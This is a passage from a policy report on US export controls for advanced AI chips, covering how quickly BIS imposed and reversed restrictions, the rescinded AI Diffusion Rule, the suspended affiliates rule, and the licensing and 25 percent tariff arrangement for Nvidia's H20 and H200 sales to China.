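| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 Jan 2025 | 15 Jan 2025 | 13 Jan 2025 | 0 |
| Rule on checks by chip factories | 15 Jan 2025 | 16 Jan 2025 | 16 Jan 2025 | 1 |

Companies had more time to comply with the last two rules than the table suggests, because BIS set separate compliance dates. The date for the AI Diffusion Rule was 15 May 2025, 122 days after the announcement.

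Each of these restrictions took legal effect within 31 days. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires about that long just between a rule's publication and its effective date. The table leaves out the time officials spent preparing each measure, which was often much longer.

### Months of preparation

*Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how BIS developed the 2022 and 2023 rules. BIS officials told GAO that they began work on the first rule in spring 2022, after receiving information from the National Security Council in January. They also drew on public comments about emerging technologies that BIS had collected in 2018. So although the rule took effect on the day of its release, BIS had been preparing it for roughly half a year.

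Much of this work went into the technical limits. BIS consulted chip specialists at the Department of Energy, experts in other agencies and companies, and an advisory committee of industry and government representatives. The Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates policy across the executive branch, then reviewed the draft and sent it to the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury. Any of them could have delayed the rule by objecting.

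The August 2022 letters came in the middle of this process. They already used the two measures that BIS adopted in October, so officials had probably settled the main features of the chip control by August. The letters let the government restrict the two leading suppliers eight weeks before the general control on AI chips took effect. In October 2023 officials again had a finished threshold when they sent Nvidia the notice that ended its grace period. Both cases show how fast the government can apply a restriction it has already designed, but they offer little evidence of how fast it could design one for an unfamiliar technology.

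The 2023 rule took longer. BIS released it 375 days after the 2022 rule it revised, having received 43 relevant comments on 78 topics and worked with its advisory committees on new technical limits. Nvidia could sell the A800 to China in the meantime, so the months of preparation mattered more than the few days between release and legal effect.

Acting alone also saved time. According to *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, the United States reportedly held inconclusive talks with allies earlier in 2022, then acted without them. Supporters argued that longer negotiations would have given China time to prepare. But US officials admitted that one country's controls would become less effective unless others joined.

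### What softens an abrupt start

BIS often includes a savings clause for goods already in transit when a restriction takes effect. Under the October 2022 rule, a shipment that was on the dock, aboard a carrier or on its way to a port of export on 7 October could still leave before midnight on 7 November. A finished machine still in the manufacturer's warehouse did not qualify, even if the customer had paid for it.

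Savings clauses do not help a company whose production depends on continuing shipments. Many chips sold outside China pass through Chinese plants for assembly or testing, and the 2022 rule could have stopped a US company from sending its own chips there. BIS issued a temporary general license, which companies could use without applying. From 21 October 2022 to 7 April 2023, it let companies not from China or certain other countries keep sending covered items to China for assembly, inspection, testing and distribution, but not to supply customers in China. The October 2023 rule added another temporary license, which lasted until the end of 2025.

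BIS also gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix one-year licenses to keep their Chinese operations running after the 2022 rule. According to CSIS, the companies saw the licenses as a warning, since BIS could decide not to extend them.

A later compliance date is simpler and treats all companies alike. BIS used one in January 2025 for *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a rule meant to stop chip designers from misleading the factories that make their chips. It extended the license requirement to certain advanced chips unless, for example, an approved designer or packaging company was involved. The rule took effect on 16 January, but companies did not have to comply with the new requirements until 31 January.

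Each of these measures leaves some trade open for longer, so BIS has to weigh the disruption to companies against the risk that buyers will use the extra time. Commenters on the 2022 rule asked for longer delays so they could study new requirements and train their staff. BIS agreed that delays reduce confusion, but argued that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Nvidia tried to bring forward its 2024 deliveries in response to a delay of only one month, which supports BIS's argument.

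### What haste costs

Many companies did not understand the October 2022 rule when it took effect. The restriction on US persons was the most immediate problem, because it applied to people already working in Chinese factories and took effect five days after the rule's release. CSIS reported that ASML told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it assessed the rule. CSIS also reported that at least 43 senior executives at Chinese chip companies were US citizens who might have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship or residence status.

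BIS held a public briefing on 13 October and published its first answers to common questions on 28 October. By then, the restriction on US persons had applied for 16 days and the equipment controls for three weeks. One commenter wrote that BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on its own rule. BIS replied that it had trained the staff who dealt with inquiries and had taken care to give consistent answers.

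GAO analyzed 145 comments on the 2022 and 2023 rules and interviewed four chip companies, two industry associations and a lawyer who advised such companies. Some companies had stopped exporting until they could work out what the rules allowed, and so lost sales that might have been legal. One with a factory in China struggled to make its suppliers understand what they could still send, which disrupted its production. GAO did not estimate the total cost, and it interviewed too few companies to show how common these problems were. Some company representatives told GAO that BIS had become better at dealing with such problems, but they still wanted quicker answers about what the rules meant.

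BIS also had to correct its own rules. Besides the ambiguous performance formula, the 2022 rule contained controls so broad that companies thought they might apply to internet routers and other telecommunications equipment, which BIS said it had not intended. The 2023 rule replaced a vague reference to other products with specific paragraphs in nine entries on the control list. In spring 2024, BIS issued another interim final rule to clarify the 2023 rule and answer industry questions, such as which computers required advance notification (BIS, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*).

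A mistake by BIS helped companies evade the controls. In 2023 it had told chip factories to be suspicious of any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold, so the warning did not cover some of the orders factories most needed to check. BIS addressed this in the January 2025 rule, which also amended and clarified the controls it had released six weeks earlier, in December 2024.

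Not all of these errors came from haste. BIS consulted its industry advisers before the 2022 rule and still had to rewrite the formula. A public proposal would have shown chip designers where the limits would fall months before they applied. The case for publishing a proposal first is stronger when a rule has complicated definitions and carries little risk of stockpiling. Companies asked BIS to return to that practice, but officials told GAO they might keep using interim final rules for future updates.

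Taking comments after issuing a rule helps only if BIS acts on them. In October 2024, a year after releasing the 2023 rules, BIS was still reviewing some of the comments on them.

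## How restrictions are suspended, withdrawn or left unenforced

BIS can lift a restriction as quickly as it can impose one. ECRA's exemption from advance notice, public comment and the 30-day wait covers rules that loosen controls as well as those that tighten them. In November 2025 BIS used the exemption to suspend a six-week-old rule without considering the comments it had invited. But BIS took a year and a half to delete another rule it had already promised not to enforce.

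### Ways to lift a control

A restriction that BIS imposed by letter is the simplest to lift, because BIS can end it with a second letter, without amending the regulations or publishing anything in the Federal Register.

BIS can also keep a license requirement and approve exports under it, as it did for parts of Nvidia's business within six days of the August 2022 letter. Officials can then choose which buyers and uses to allow, and can attach conditions. But sellers usually have to keep applying for licenses, and officials can become stricter again without announcing a change of policy.

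A rule that softens the license review policy, like the one BIS issued for the H200 in January 2026, helps every applicant at once.

The remaining methods apply to whole rules. BIS can suspend a rule for a fixed term, after which its requirements apply again. It can also announce, with just a press release, that it will not enforce a rule. The text then stays in the regulations, and companies that ignore it depend on officials keeping their word. Finally, BIS can repeal a rule by publishing another that deletes its text, and would then have to issue a new rule to restore the restriction.

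Companies on the Entity List have a harder time getting relief because the End-User Review Committee must be unanimous even to modify an entry, according to a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2025). A single department can therefore block any change in a company's favor.

### ZTE in 2018

BIS cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its US suppliers with a denial order on 15 April 2018, and ZTE regained access on 13 July, 89 days later. A denial order penalises a company for breaking the export rules by barring it from obtaining goods, software and technology under US export jurisdiction.

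When ZTE settled an earlier case in March 2017, BIS agreed to suspend a denial order as long as the company kept to the terms. On 6 March 2018, ZTE admitted making false statements in two letters about how it had disciplined 39 employees involved in the original violations (BIS, 2018). BIS gave the company a chance to respond and activated the order 40 days after the admission. The order took effect immediately and was due to last until 13 March 2025, according to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018).

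ZTE needed US parts to make smartphones and build networks, so the order threatened its survival. On 13 May, President Trump unexpectedly tweeted that he and China's President Xi were working on a way to get the company back into business. The Commerce Department reached a deal with ZTE on 7 June. The Benton Institute's *Commerce Dept Lifts Ban on US Suppliers Selling to Chinese Firm ZTE* lists the terms:

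- ZTE would pay a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow.
- It would replace its board and senior leadership.
- It would pay for a team of US compliance officers to monitor it for 10 years.

The Commerce Department (2018) lifted the order 36 days after the deal, shortly after ZTE deposited the $400 million. BIS (2018) could still claim the $400 million and impose a new ten-year denial order if ZTE broke the new terms during a ten-year probation. Even so, members of both parties in Congress supported legislation to reinstate the ban, according to *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018), a law firm's alert.

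The ZTE case differs from the chip controls because BIS was punishing one company for breaking the law. It also predates ECRA, which Trump signed a month after BIS lifted the order. But it shows that a restriction can end long before its official term does. The order was supposed to last nearly seven years, and ZTE served less than 4 percent of that. Lifting the order had been a key Chinese demand during trade tensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE after the Chinese firm pays $1.4-billion penalty* (2018).

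### Chip-design software in 2025

In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software and related hardware that they needed a license to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The restriction therefore lasted between one month and about ten weeks.

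BIS could reverse the restriction easily because it had no rule to repeal. The reason for the reversal is hard to reconcile with the purpose of such letters, because China's concession on magnets did not reduce the risk that buyers would misuse the software. Either officials had not considered that risk very serious, or they decided that access to the magnets was worth accepting it.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

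BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Earlier controls had focused on China and other sensitive destinations. This rule introduced a license requirement for advanced AI chips worldwide and then sorted countries into three tiers:

- The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 countries that work closely with it on intelligence, security and semiconductors. The rule exempted them from licensing.
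- The second tier included most of the world. BIS would presume approval for data centers that applied for a general authorization to receive chips. The rule also limited the total computing power each company could install in each country.
- The third tier included China, Russia and North Korea, where BIS would presume denial.

A customer could receive chips without a license up to a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million a year, which the White House described as about 1,700 advanced GPUs. That was enough for a university or a small company, but far too little for a large commercial data center.

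The tiers were meant to stop Chinese companies from getting or using chips through other countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes this diversion as the rule's main target.

The rule also created ECCN 4E091, which controlled model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A company with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so chip controls alone would not stop a foreign developer from obtaining a finished US model. The control covered only the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A related foreign direct product rule extended the control to certain weights produced abroad.

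### Why the government abandoned it

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The public comment period was still open and due to end on 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

BIS rescinded the rule because it considered it too bureaucratic, harmful to US diplomacy and a burden on innovation, according to Freshfields' *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Notice of "High Probability" Enforcement* (2025). The diplomatic objection mainly concerned countries in the second tier. BIS argued that the rule damaged relations with them, according to Mondaq's *Reversal of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules*. Friendly governments outside the group of 18 would have had to accept US limits on how much computing power companies could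 install on their territory. Morrison Foerster reported protests from industry and US allies.

Two weeks before the announcement, the AI developer Anthropic had urged the government to keep and strengthen the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential to competing with China and curbing chip smuggling.

The objections to the tiers were reasonable, because most second-tier buyers had no connection to China and would still have faced limits. But BIS dropped the rule before it had a narrower way to deal with diversion. It returned to the problem in November 2026, with controls on rented computing power and on a short list of countries.

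### A rule that remained on the books

BIS said on 13 May 2025 that it would publish a notice rescinding the rule and issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. It told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. It published the rescission 555 days later, on 19 November 2026.

During that time, the written rules and BIS's enforcement policy often conflicted. Suppose a US company sold several thousand H100 chips to a Brazilian data center in early 2026. The regulations required a license, because Brazil was in the second tier and the order was too large for the small-buyer allowance. Under BIS's announced policy, the company could ship without one. The company probably ran little risk, since BIS later said it had never enforced the rule, but its lawyers had to explain to banks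 and business partners why the company could ignore a published regulation.

Some provisions of the Diffusion Rule restated earlier BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster noted that companies could not be sure whether these still applied. BIS eventually kept some of the rule, including a license exception for manufacturing advanced computing products, but a company that wanted to use that exception in 2025 or 2026 had to guess whether BIS still recognized it.

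The most serious dispute was over renting out computing power. BIS had long advised that providing computing power to a customer was not an export, because the provider sent no goods, software or technology. The October 2023 rule restricted shipping chips to third countries "for" a company headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this included renting. After BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, Chinese companies appeared free to use rented chips in other countries even if they could not buy those chips (National Law Review, 2026).

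In November 2026 BIS claimed that the 2023 rule had already required a license for exports to a data center if a Chinese company used more than half of its computing power. It told companies that had violated this requirement to report themselves. This surprised many of them, and Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had supported a bill to expand its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. If so, companies had some reason to think the existing rules allowed remote access. The bill has not become law.

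BIS could have repealed the rule in May 2025 by publishing a short rule that deleted the text, and ECRA would have let the repeal take effect at once. The repeal apparently took so long because the government had not settled on a replacement. WilmerHale sees signs of a split between agencies over the November 2026 rule, which BIS issued but did not write. But BIS did not have to wait for the new rule, and an earlier repeal would at least have let companies know what the regulations required.

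### The affiliates rule

BIS used a more orderly method for its affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed organizations. Before the rule, the list covered a listed company and its branches in the same country, but covered a legally separate subsidiary only if BIS listed it too. BIS worried that listed companies could create new subsidiaries to buy what they could not buy themselves.

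From 29 September 2025, the restrictions automatically applied to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed organizations. Their stakes were added together, so the rule would cover a joint venture in which one listed company held 30 percent and another held 20 percent. The Treasury Department has long used a similar test for financial sanctions.

For AI chips, the rule changed little where the parent was Chinese, because sellers already needed a license if a buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. It mattered more for other goods, including ordinary products that an unlisted subsidiary could previously buy without a license. Exporters could no longer just check a customer's name against a government list. They also had to find out who owned the customer, and BIS could hold them liable for an illegal sale even if the mistake was honest.

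To ease the rule's introduction, BIS issued a temporary general license that allowed certain transactions with affiliates until 28 November 2025. On 1 November the White House announced a one-year suspension of the rule as part of a trade agreement with China. BIS put the suspension into effect nine days later, when the rule had been in force for 42 days. A government shutdown had prevented officials from adding the rule to the online edition of the regulations, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* (2025).

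BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the new requirements on 10 November 2025 and included instructions for restoring them on 10 November 2026, so they would return unless officials acted. BIS expected the suspension to save companies only 245 license applications over the year, which suggests that checking ownership was a much larger burden than applying for licenses.

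On 23 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the trade truce but did not say whether the Affiliates Rule would also stay suspended. Companies had to assume that it would while preparing for the possibility that it wouldn't, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). BIS published an extension of the suspension on 9 November, the last day of the original period. The rule is now suspended until 10 January 2027 and will then return unless BIS acts again. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised it.

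Specialists have struggled to explain what a suspension means. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says exporters must still resolve doubts about a customer's ownership during the suspension. This seems to conflict with BIS's statement that it was suspending all the changes made by the affiliates rule, because that rule introduced the duty.

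### How long each reversal took

The table has the same layout as the one for restrictions. "Days" is the number of days from the announcement to the legal effect, and the last column shows the time from the start of the restriction to the date its reversal took effect.

| Reversal | Announced or notified | Published in the Federal Register | Legal effect | Days | Days after the restriction began |
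|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial order on ZTE lifted | 7 Jun 2018 | 23 Jul 2018 | 13 Jul 2018 | 36 | 89 |
| Letters on chip-design software withdrawn | Early Jul 2025 | Not published | Early Jul 2025 | About 0 | About 30 to 70 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: promise not to enforce | 13 May 2025 | Not published | None; text unchanged | 0 in practice | 120 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: formal repeal | 13 May 2025 | 19 Nov 2026 | 19 Nov 2026 | 555 | 675 |
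| Affiliates rule: one-year suspension | 1 Nov 2025 | 12 Nov 2025 | 10 Nov 2025 | 9 | 42 |
| Affiliates rule: two-month extension | 23 Sep 2026 | 9 Nov 2026 | 9 Nov 2026 | 47 | Already suspended |

For ZTE, the announcement date is the date of the deal, and the 36 days gave the company time to meet the deal's terms. For the extension, it is the date Bessent announced the longer truce.

The restrictions in the earlier table all took legal effect within 31 days of their announcement, while reversals have taken from about zero to 555 days. BIS has a reason to impose restrictions quickly because buyers could stockpile before they take effect. It has less reason to hurry when lifting them, because a promise not to enforce a rule already gives companies most of what they want.

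### What a reversal cannot undo

If BIS relaxes a control and later restores it, buyers keep the chips they received in between. Buyers who expect the control to return have a reason to order more than they currently need. Nvidia's Chinese customers are well placed to do so because, according to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese antitrust conditions from 2020 require the company to let them buy a year's supply of its GPUs.

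The same problem arose outside China after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. According to the National Law Review, demand for chips grew in neighboring countries as operators built data centers to rent computing power to Chinese companies. This trade began before the reversal, so the reversal did not cause all of it. But by the time BIS restricted the trade in November 2026, many of the chips were already installed. BIS gave operators with large Chinese customers 90 days to get a license if they wanted to continue, and warned that they could otherwise "face future export restrictions". That threat matters mainly to operators that want more US chips.

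Sellers cannot count on recovering lost sales after a restriction ends. After BIS approved the H20 for China in August 2025, the Chinese government raised security concerns about the chip. ZTE had to start rebuilding its business when the ban on it ended. A customer that switches suppliers has to test new products and often rewrite software, and once it has paid for that, it has less reason to switch back. Chinese policy already favored domestic suppliers, so it is difficult to say how many customers were lost because BIS reversed its restrictions too late.

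Companies also change their behavior when they expect a restriction to return. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) advises exporters to prepare for ownership checks now, and those that do bear some of the affiliates rule's cost while it is suspended. Buyers can prepare too, because BIS has published the suspension's end date and the subsidiaries of listed companies can see how long they have to place their orders.

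## The Nvidia H20 and H200: one policy reversed several times

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it could no longer sell its H20 chip to China without a license. Nine months later BIS was ready to consider license applications for the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power. The Chinese government then restricted imports, and in November 2026 Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping the H200 to China, even though BIS had approved large sales.

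### The H20 letter and its cost

The government told Nvidia about the license requirement on 9 April 2025 and said on 14 April that it would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed this the next day and warned investors of charges of about $5.5 billion, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. AMD, whose MI308 chip also needed a license, estimated its possible costs at about $800 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*.

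Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 thresholds, so the control list did not block its sale. The worry was that Chinese companies would connect large numbers of H20s into supercomputers. One group quoted by Fidelity wrote that the Chinese internet company Tencent had already installed them in a facility used to train a large model. The group thought that both this facility and the supercomputer on which the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model probably broke existing rules on supercomputers. If the group was right, the problem was enforcement, because officials would have had to prove what a buyer in China had built. A license requirement let them block the sale beforehand.

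The charge came to $4.5 billion, $1 billion less than Nvidia had warned. It covered H20 stock the company no longer expected to sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement began and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales the following quarter, which would bring lost sales over the two quarters to about $10.5 billion. Adding the $4.5 billion charge to that figure would involve double counting, because the charge is largely the cost of making chips whose sale would have brought in the lost revenue.

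Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company could not further weaken its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H20 and H200, to comply. He argued that the policy assumed China could not make AI chips, an assumption he called "clearly wrong", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll* (2025). Despite the loss, Nvidia's revenue that quarter rose 12 percent from the previous one, to $44.1 billion.

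### Licenses for a 15 percent share

On 14 July 2025, 96 days after the first notice, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licenses for the H20. AMD received a similar assurance for the MI308, though both chips still required licenses.

The administration had insisted throughout its trade talks with China that the H20 was not up for discussion. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". China had agreed to release more rare earth minerals. Bessent's explanation was unrelated to supercomputers, and it gave Chinese officials a reason to treat later US security claims about chips as bargaining positions.

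The government granted some licenses in August, and the administration said it would take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. But officials had only expressed an "expectation" of payment and published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia warned in a filing that such a request could lead to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay, according to Fortune (2025). Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

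The licenses allowed Nvidia to ship certain H20s to certain customers, but it had shipped none under them by late August, according to a company filing quoted by Capital Brief (2025). Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast but thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the quarter to October if political problems were resolved. They were not resolved, and Nvidia reportedly halted production after the Chinese government banned the chip on security grounds, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates, But China Tensions Cloud Its A.I. Chip* (2025).

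H20 sales that quarter were $50 million, about 1 percent of H20 sales in the quarter when the restriction began. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large orders had never materialized, according to the market research firm TrendForce. The government's 15 percent share would have been $7.5 million.

### The H200 for 25 percent

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the US government would collect 25 percent. He said AMD and Intel would get similar terms, but he excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump approves sale of advanced Nvidia AI chips to approved Chinese customers* (2025).

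David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, and others in the administration believed that access to advanced US chips would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Stewart Baker, a former official at the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, called the idea of keeping China dependent "a delusion", because China would keep building its own industry regardless of what it could buy. James Mulvenon, an expert on the Chinese military, also doubted that Beijing would accept long-term dependence, but was among those who expected the decision to have a more limited effect. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security* (2025) reported all three views.

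A group of Democratic senators argued that the H200 was vastly better than anything China could make and would help China's military build deadlier weapons and carry out cyberattacks. They also noted that DeepSeek had just called its lack of access to advanced US chips its biggest obstacle to competing with US companies, according to Lokmat Times' *Trump’s chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025).

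Much of this disagreement depends on whether H200s would replace Chinese chips or add to them. Imports would give China more computing power and take little revenue from Huawei if Huawei can sell every AI chip it makes. But if it has to compete for customers, imports could reduce the revenue it needs to improve its products. China's later restrictions on the H200 suggest that its officials took this second possibility seriously, which gives Sacks's argument some support. The restrictions also support Baker, because Beijing could refuse to let its companies become dependent on imported chips. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reports that by 13 January 2026 Sacks himself was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200.

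### The terms of the January 2026 rule

BIS implemented Trump's announcement 38 days later, on 15 January 2026, with the rule that introduced case-by-case review for the H200 and AMD's MI325X. It gave little reason for the change beyond the need for US leadership in technology and AI, and offered no new assessment of what the Chinese military could do with an H200. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in a press release that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales would strengthen the US technology industry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

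Besides the laboratory tests, technical ceilings and shipment cap, applicants had to meet conditions on supply and users:

- Exports to China must not delay any US customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for US users.
- The chips must not go to military or weapons users, and such users must not get remote access to them.
- The buyer must have procedures for checking its own customers and must describe the physical security of its site.
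- The seller must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.

The cap of half of US shipments is looser than it may seem because it counts everything the seller has shipped to US customers since the product's launch. It therefore does not shrink as the product becomes outdated. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers by the time it applied, it could send up to 500,000 to China, even if US customers had since moved on to newer chips.

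If the buyer rents out computing power, a less noticed condition bars both the buyer and its customers from transferring the weights of a model trained on the chips to users not named on the license, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a customer from training a model on rented H200s and publishing its weights for anyone to download. Several leading Chinese developers release their models this way.

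BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. For example, BIS could consider an application for an Alibaba data center in Shanghai case by case, but would presumptively deny an identical application for one in Malaysia. This difference is odd if the main concern is military use, since US officials are less likely to be able to inspect the Shanghai site. It makes more sense if the purpose was to let US companies compete in the Chinese market.

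BIS said it would routinely check applicants' statements, but most of the important facts would be in China, and the seller would have to rely on its customer for many of them. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing the day before the rule took effect, lawmakers and expert witnesses did not think China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but they all warned against giving it more access to advanced chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

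### How the government collected the 25 percent

The government charged a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China, rather than making payment a condition of a license in the January rule. An import tariff looks less like a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids.

The two measures work together. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia could in principle ship it directly to China. But case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, where an independent laboratory must also test samples of the chips. A seller that wants a realistic chance of a license must therefore bring the chips through US customs first.

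Trump signed the tariff order on 14 January, and it took effect the next day, together with the BIS rule. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) sets a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips but exempts those for US data centers, research, startups, public agencies and several other domestic uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains that the duty therefore falls mainly on chips not intended for use in the United States. Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026) reports that the White House announcement named the H200 and MI325X as covered products.

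Suppose Nvidia imports an H200 with a customs value of $20,000 and then exports it to Tencent. Nvidia owes a $5,000 tariff when the chip enters the United States. Importers can often reclaim duties on goods they later export, a refund known as drawback, but the order rules this out. The 15 percent arrangement would have given the government a share of the revenue from completed sales, whereas the importer owes the tariff even if the Chinese government later stops the chip at the border.

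The order's official purpose was to protect national security by reducing US dependence on foreign chips. It said the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. A duty could encourage Nvidia to have more H200s made in the United States, but taxing chips about to leave the country does little to reduce US dependence on imports.

### Whether a payment fits a security rationale

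Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the H200 decision showed that national security was "for sale". He wanted export decisions based on security alone, not on offers from "the highest bidder". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, made much the same complaint. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, objected more to the lack of a plan, calling the administration's approach "haphazard and transactional".

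Nvidia's payment of 25 percent to the Treasury does nothing to make the sale safer. A chip that would help the Chinese military is just as useful to it after Nvidia has paid, and if the chip is harmless, the government has no security reason to require a license for it.

The administration can answer that approving a sale and applying the tariff are separate decisions. Reviewers consider the buyer, the chip and the safeguards, and the tariff then gives taxpayers a share of a sale officials have already judged acceptable. The text of the January rule supports this answer, because BIS can refuse an application however much money the sale would raise. A White House spokesman said the administration was pursuing dominance in AI "without compromising on national security".

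In practice, the two decisions were harder to separate. Trump announced the permission and the payment together, before BIS had written any conditions, and the law-firm note in JD Supra (2026) describes the January rule as implementing his offer of sales in exchange for the fee. The government also earns more when it approves more sales. This gives critics reason to doubt approvals that BIS does not explain, although it does not prove that money influenced any license.

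The payment also works against the administration's own strategy if the aim is to keep Chinese companies buying from Nvidia instead of Huawei, because a 25 percent charge makes Nvidia's chips more expensive or less profitable to sell. The rule already had a volume limit to restrict sales without banning them, so the charge wasn't needed for that. The payment is easiest to explain as revenue, or as something Trump could point to when opponents accused him of giving the chips away.

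### Chips approved, held and delivered

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published details of the licenses. Its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, used a power under ECRA to release application information that the government normally keeps confidential. BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for Chinese companies by 11 May 2026, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported that the approvals covered 21 applications.

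The approved sales included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These 272,000 chips were nearly a third of the total. The Defense Department has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military. That does not automatically make a company a "military end user" under the EAR, so the ban on military users was narrower than it sounded, and BIS could approve the sales without breaking its own conditions.

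The number of approved chips is a poor guide to how many reached China. The disclosure listed approved sales to Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi as "not shipped", according to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The figures below come from different sources and cover different periods:

| Stage | Quantity | Date or period |
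|---|---|---|
| Requests in license applications | More than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approvals | 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs | By 11 May 2026 |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | November 2026 |
| Deliveries to several large internet companies | About 10,000 H200s each | The months before November 2026 |
| Nvidia's sales | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |

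A request gives the number of chips a seller hoped to ship, which may be far more than its customers had firmly ordered. The figures for Hong Kong and for deliveries come from a Reuters account in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Washington had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports because it wanted to reduce dependence on US technology.

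Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion* (2026) points out that Nvidia's sales figure includes other Hopper products, so it does not measure H200 sales alone. The figure is roughly consistent with the reported deliveries. If ten companies had each received 10,000 chips at $24,000 apiece, the total would have been $2.4 billion.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are harder to account for, because $2.4 billion spread over that many chips would be $4,000 each, far too low a price for an H200. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters or not yet recorded them, or the Reuters estimate may be too high. Any of those chips that had entered the United States first, as the licensing policy required, would normally have incurred the tariff already.

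### Nvidia stops shipping

Two days before the committee's disclosure, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason. Nvidia had earned $2.4 billion from them in the latest quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

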